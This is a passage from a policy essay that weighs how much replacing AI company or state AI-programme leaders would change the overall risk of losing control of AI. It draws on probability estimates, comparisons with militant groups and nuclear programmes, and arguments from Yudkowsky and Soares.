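Four projects would together be as safe as one with a 20 per cent risk only if each cut its own risk to about 5.4 per cent. A split led by the more cautious members might achieve that, as some militant splinters were more restrained than their parent groups. The calculation also assumes that the projects fail independently. Projects that copy one another's rules or react to the same pressures tend to fail together, and if four projects with a 20 per cent risk each always did so, the chance of any failure would stay at 20 per cent. A small splinter's failure would also probably do less harm than a large company's.

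After the attack on his home, Altman compared the struggle over AI to a "ring of power" and proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring, according to The Decoder. Sharing would reduce the danger that one person abuses the technology. Publishing model weights would also add to the number of projects in the table, but letting the public use a model that one company still runs would not.

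### State programmes

A government's AI project would have both a political leader and a technical director, and either could be the more cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry to make both less cautious. They recall that Manhattan Project scientists feared a test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of the technology rather than fall behind. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reasoned similarly in September 2026 when he said that America could not pause because China would not.

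Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the atomic bomb's design, chaired a committee that advised in October 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later, and the United States tested its first such device in 1952. The government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after his advice had already failed, so his removal cannot explain the programme's direction. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 on grounds of conscience, and his departure did not slow that project either.

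Restraint has more effect when it comes from the person with the final say, as Khamenei's ban on nuclear weapons did in Iran. If a head of state had limited an AI programme against his generals' wishes, his death could end those limits. If a foreign state killed him, that would also strengthen the generals' case against the limits. A technical director who urged caution would be easier to overrule while alive, so his death would probably matter less.

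### Where the analogy breaks down

AI projects don't compete by committing atrocities, since a harmful product drives away customers and brings lawsuits. The closest parallel to outbidding is the race to release more capable models, which began long before anyone attacked an executive. Companies also have no armed wing to avenge a leader. Of the four routes by which a removal can worsen violence, successor selection applies best to AI projects, and loss of control applies mainly where members hold copies of the model weights.

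AI knowledge is also more widely spread than knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb. Much of it is in published papers and open code, and thousands of people at competing companies know the rest. Losing one expert therefore matters less than it did in Iran's weapons work. But the leading companies now publish less about their newest methods, so the difference may be shrinking.

Law makes a violent struggle to lead a company very unlikely, and it lets critics keep speaking out. Directors can appoint a new chief executive the same day, and a losing candidate can sue or resign. Dissenters in the GIA or al-Shabaab risked death, but Coxon could publish his reasons when he left Anthropic.

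A small rise in recklessness could matter more in an AI project than it did in most armed groups, even if it is less likely to happen, because the harm could be harder to stop or undo. Algeria's government and its militias eventually contained the GIA, and Hamas stopped its suicide bombings. But a government cannot recall published model weights, and if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, there would be no second attempt after a mistake.

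### Lawful removal and the weight of incentives

Boards, shareholders, courts and regulators can remove a leader without most of the harm of violence. They can give reasons, line up a successor first, attach conditions to the appointment, and reverse the decision if it proves mistaken. But a lawful removal can also put someone less careful in charge. For example, investors who think a rival is pulling ahead may dismiss a chief executive for being too slow.

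Some of the people most worried about AI think the choice of leader hardly matters. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Altman could not stop the race even if he wanted to. If he tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. If he succeeded, competitors would carry on. He therefore has some power to make things worse but little to make them better. On that view, replacing a reckless leader with a cautious one would gain little, while replacing a cautious leader with a reckless one could do damage.

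When several companies are running AI projects, replacing one leader has a limited effect on the combined risk. If four independent companies each have a 20 per cent chance of dropping their safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 59 per cent. If a worse leader raised one company's risk to 30 per cent, the total would rise to 64 per cent. If a better leader cut it to 10 per cent, the total would fall to 54 per cent. Even if a court closed one company completely, the total would fall only to 49 per cent, and by less if its staff went to work for the others.

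Individuals still have some influence. OpenAI's managers chose to pause parts of their work after the Hugging Face break-in. In 2021 several senior people who had left OpenAI, partly because they wanted more attention to safety, founded Anthropic. The company employs people like Hubinger, but it also became OpenAI's strongest competitor. The supplement describes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as the least bad of the company leaders because he has kept his word, though it presents this as a low-confidence judgement. It also reports that other people feared him enough to start AI companies of their own. A stranger is unlikely to be able to tell which leaders are cautious if insiders who have met them cannot agree.

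Rules that bind whoever is in charge would make succession matter less. Yudkowsky's treaty is the most drastic version, and the compulsory audits that OpenAI has lobbied against are a modest one. Companies can also bind themselves, but in September Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that it was not the only company without one.
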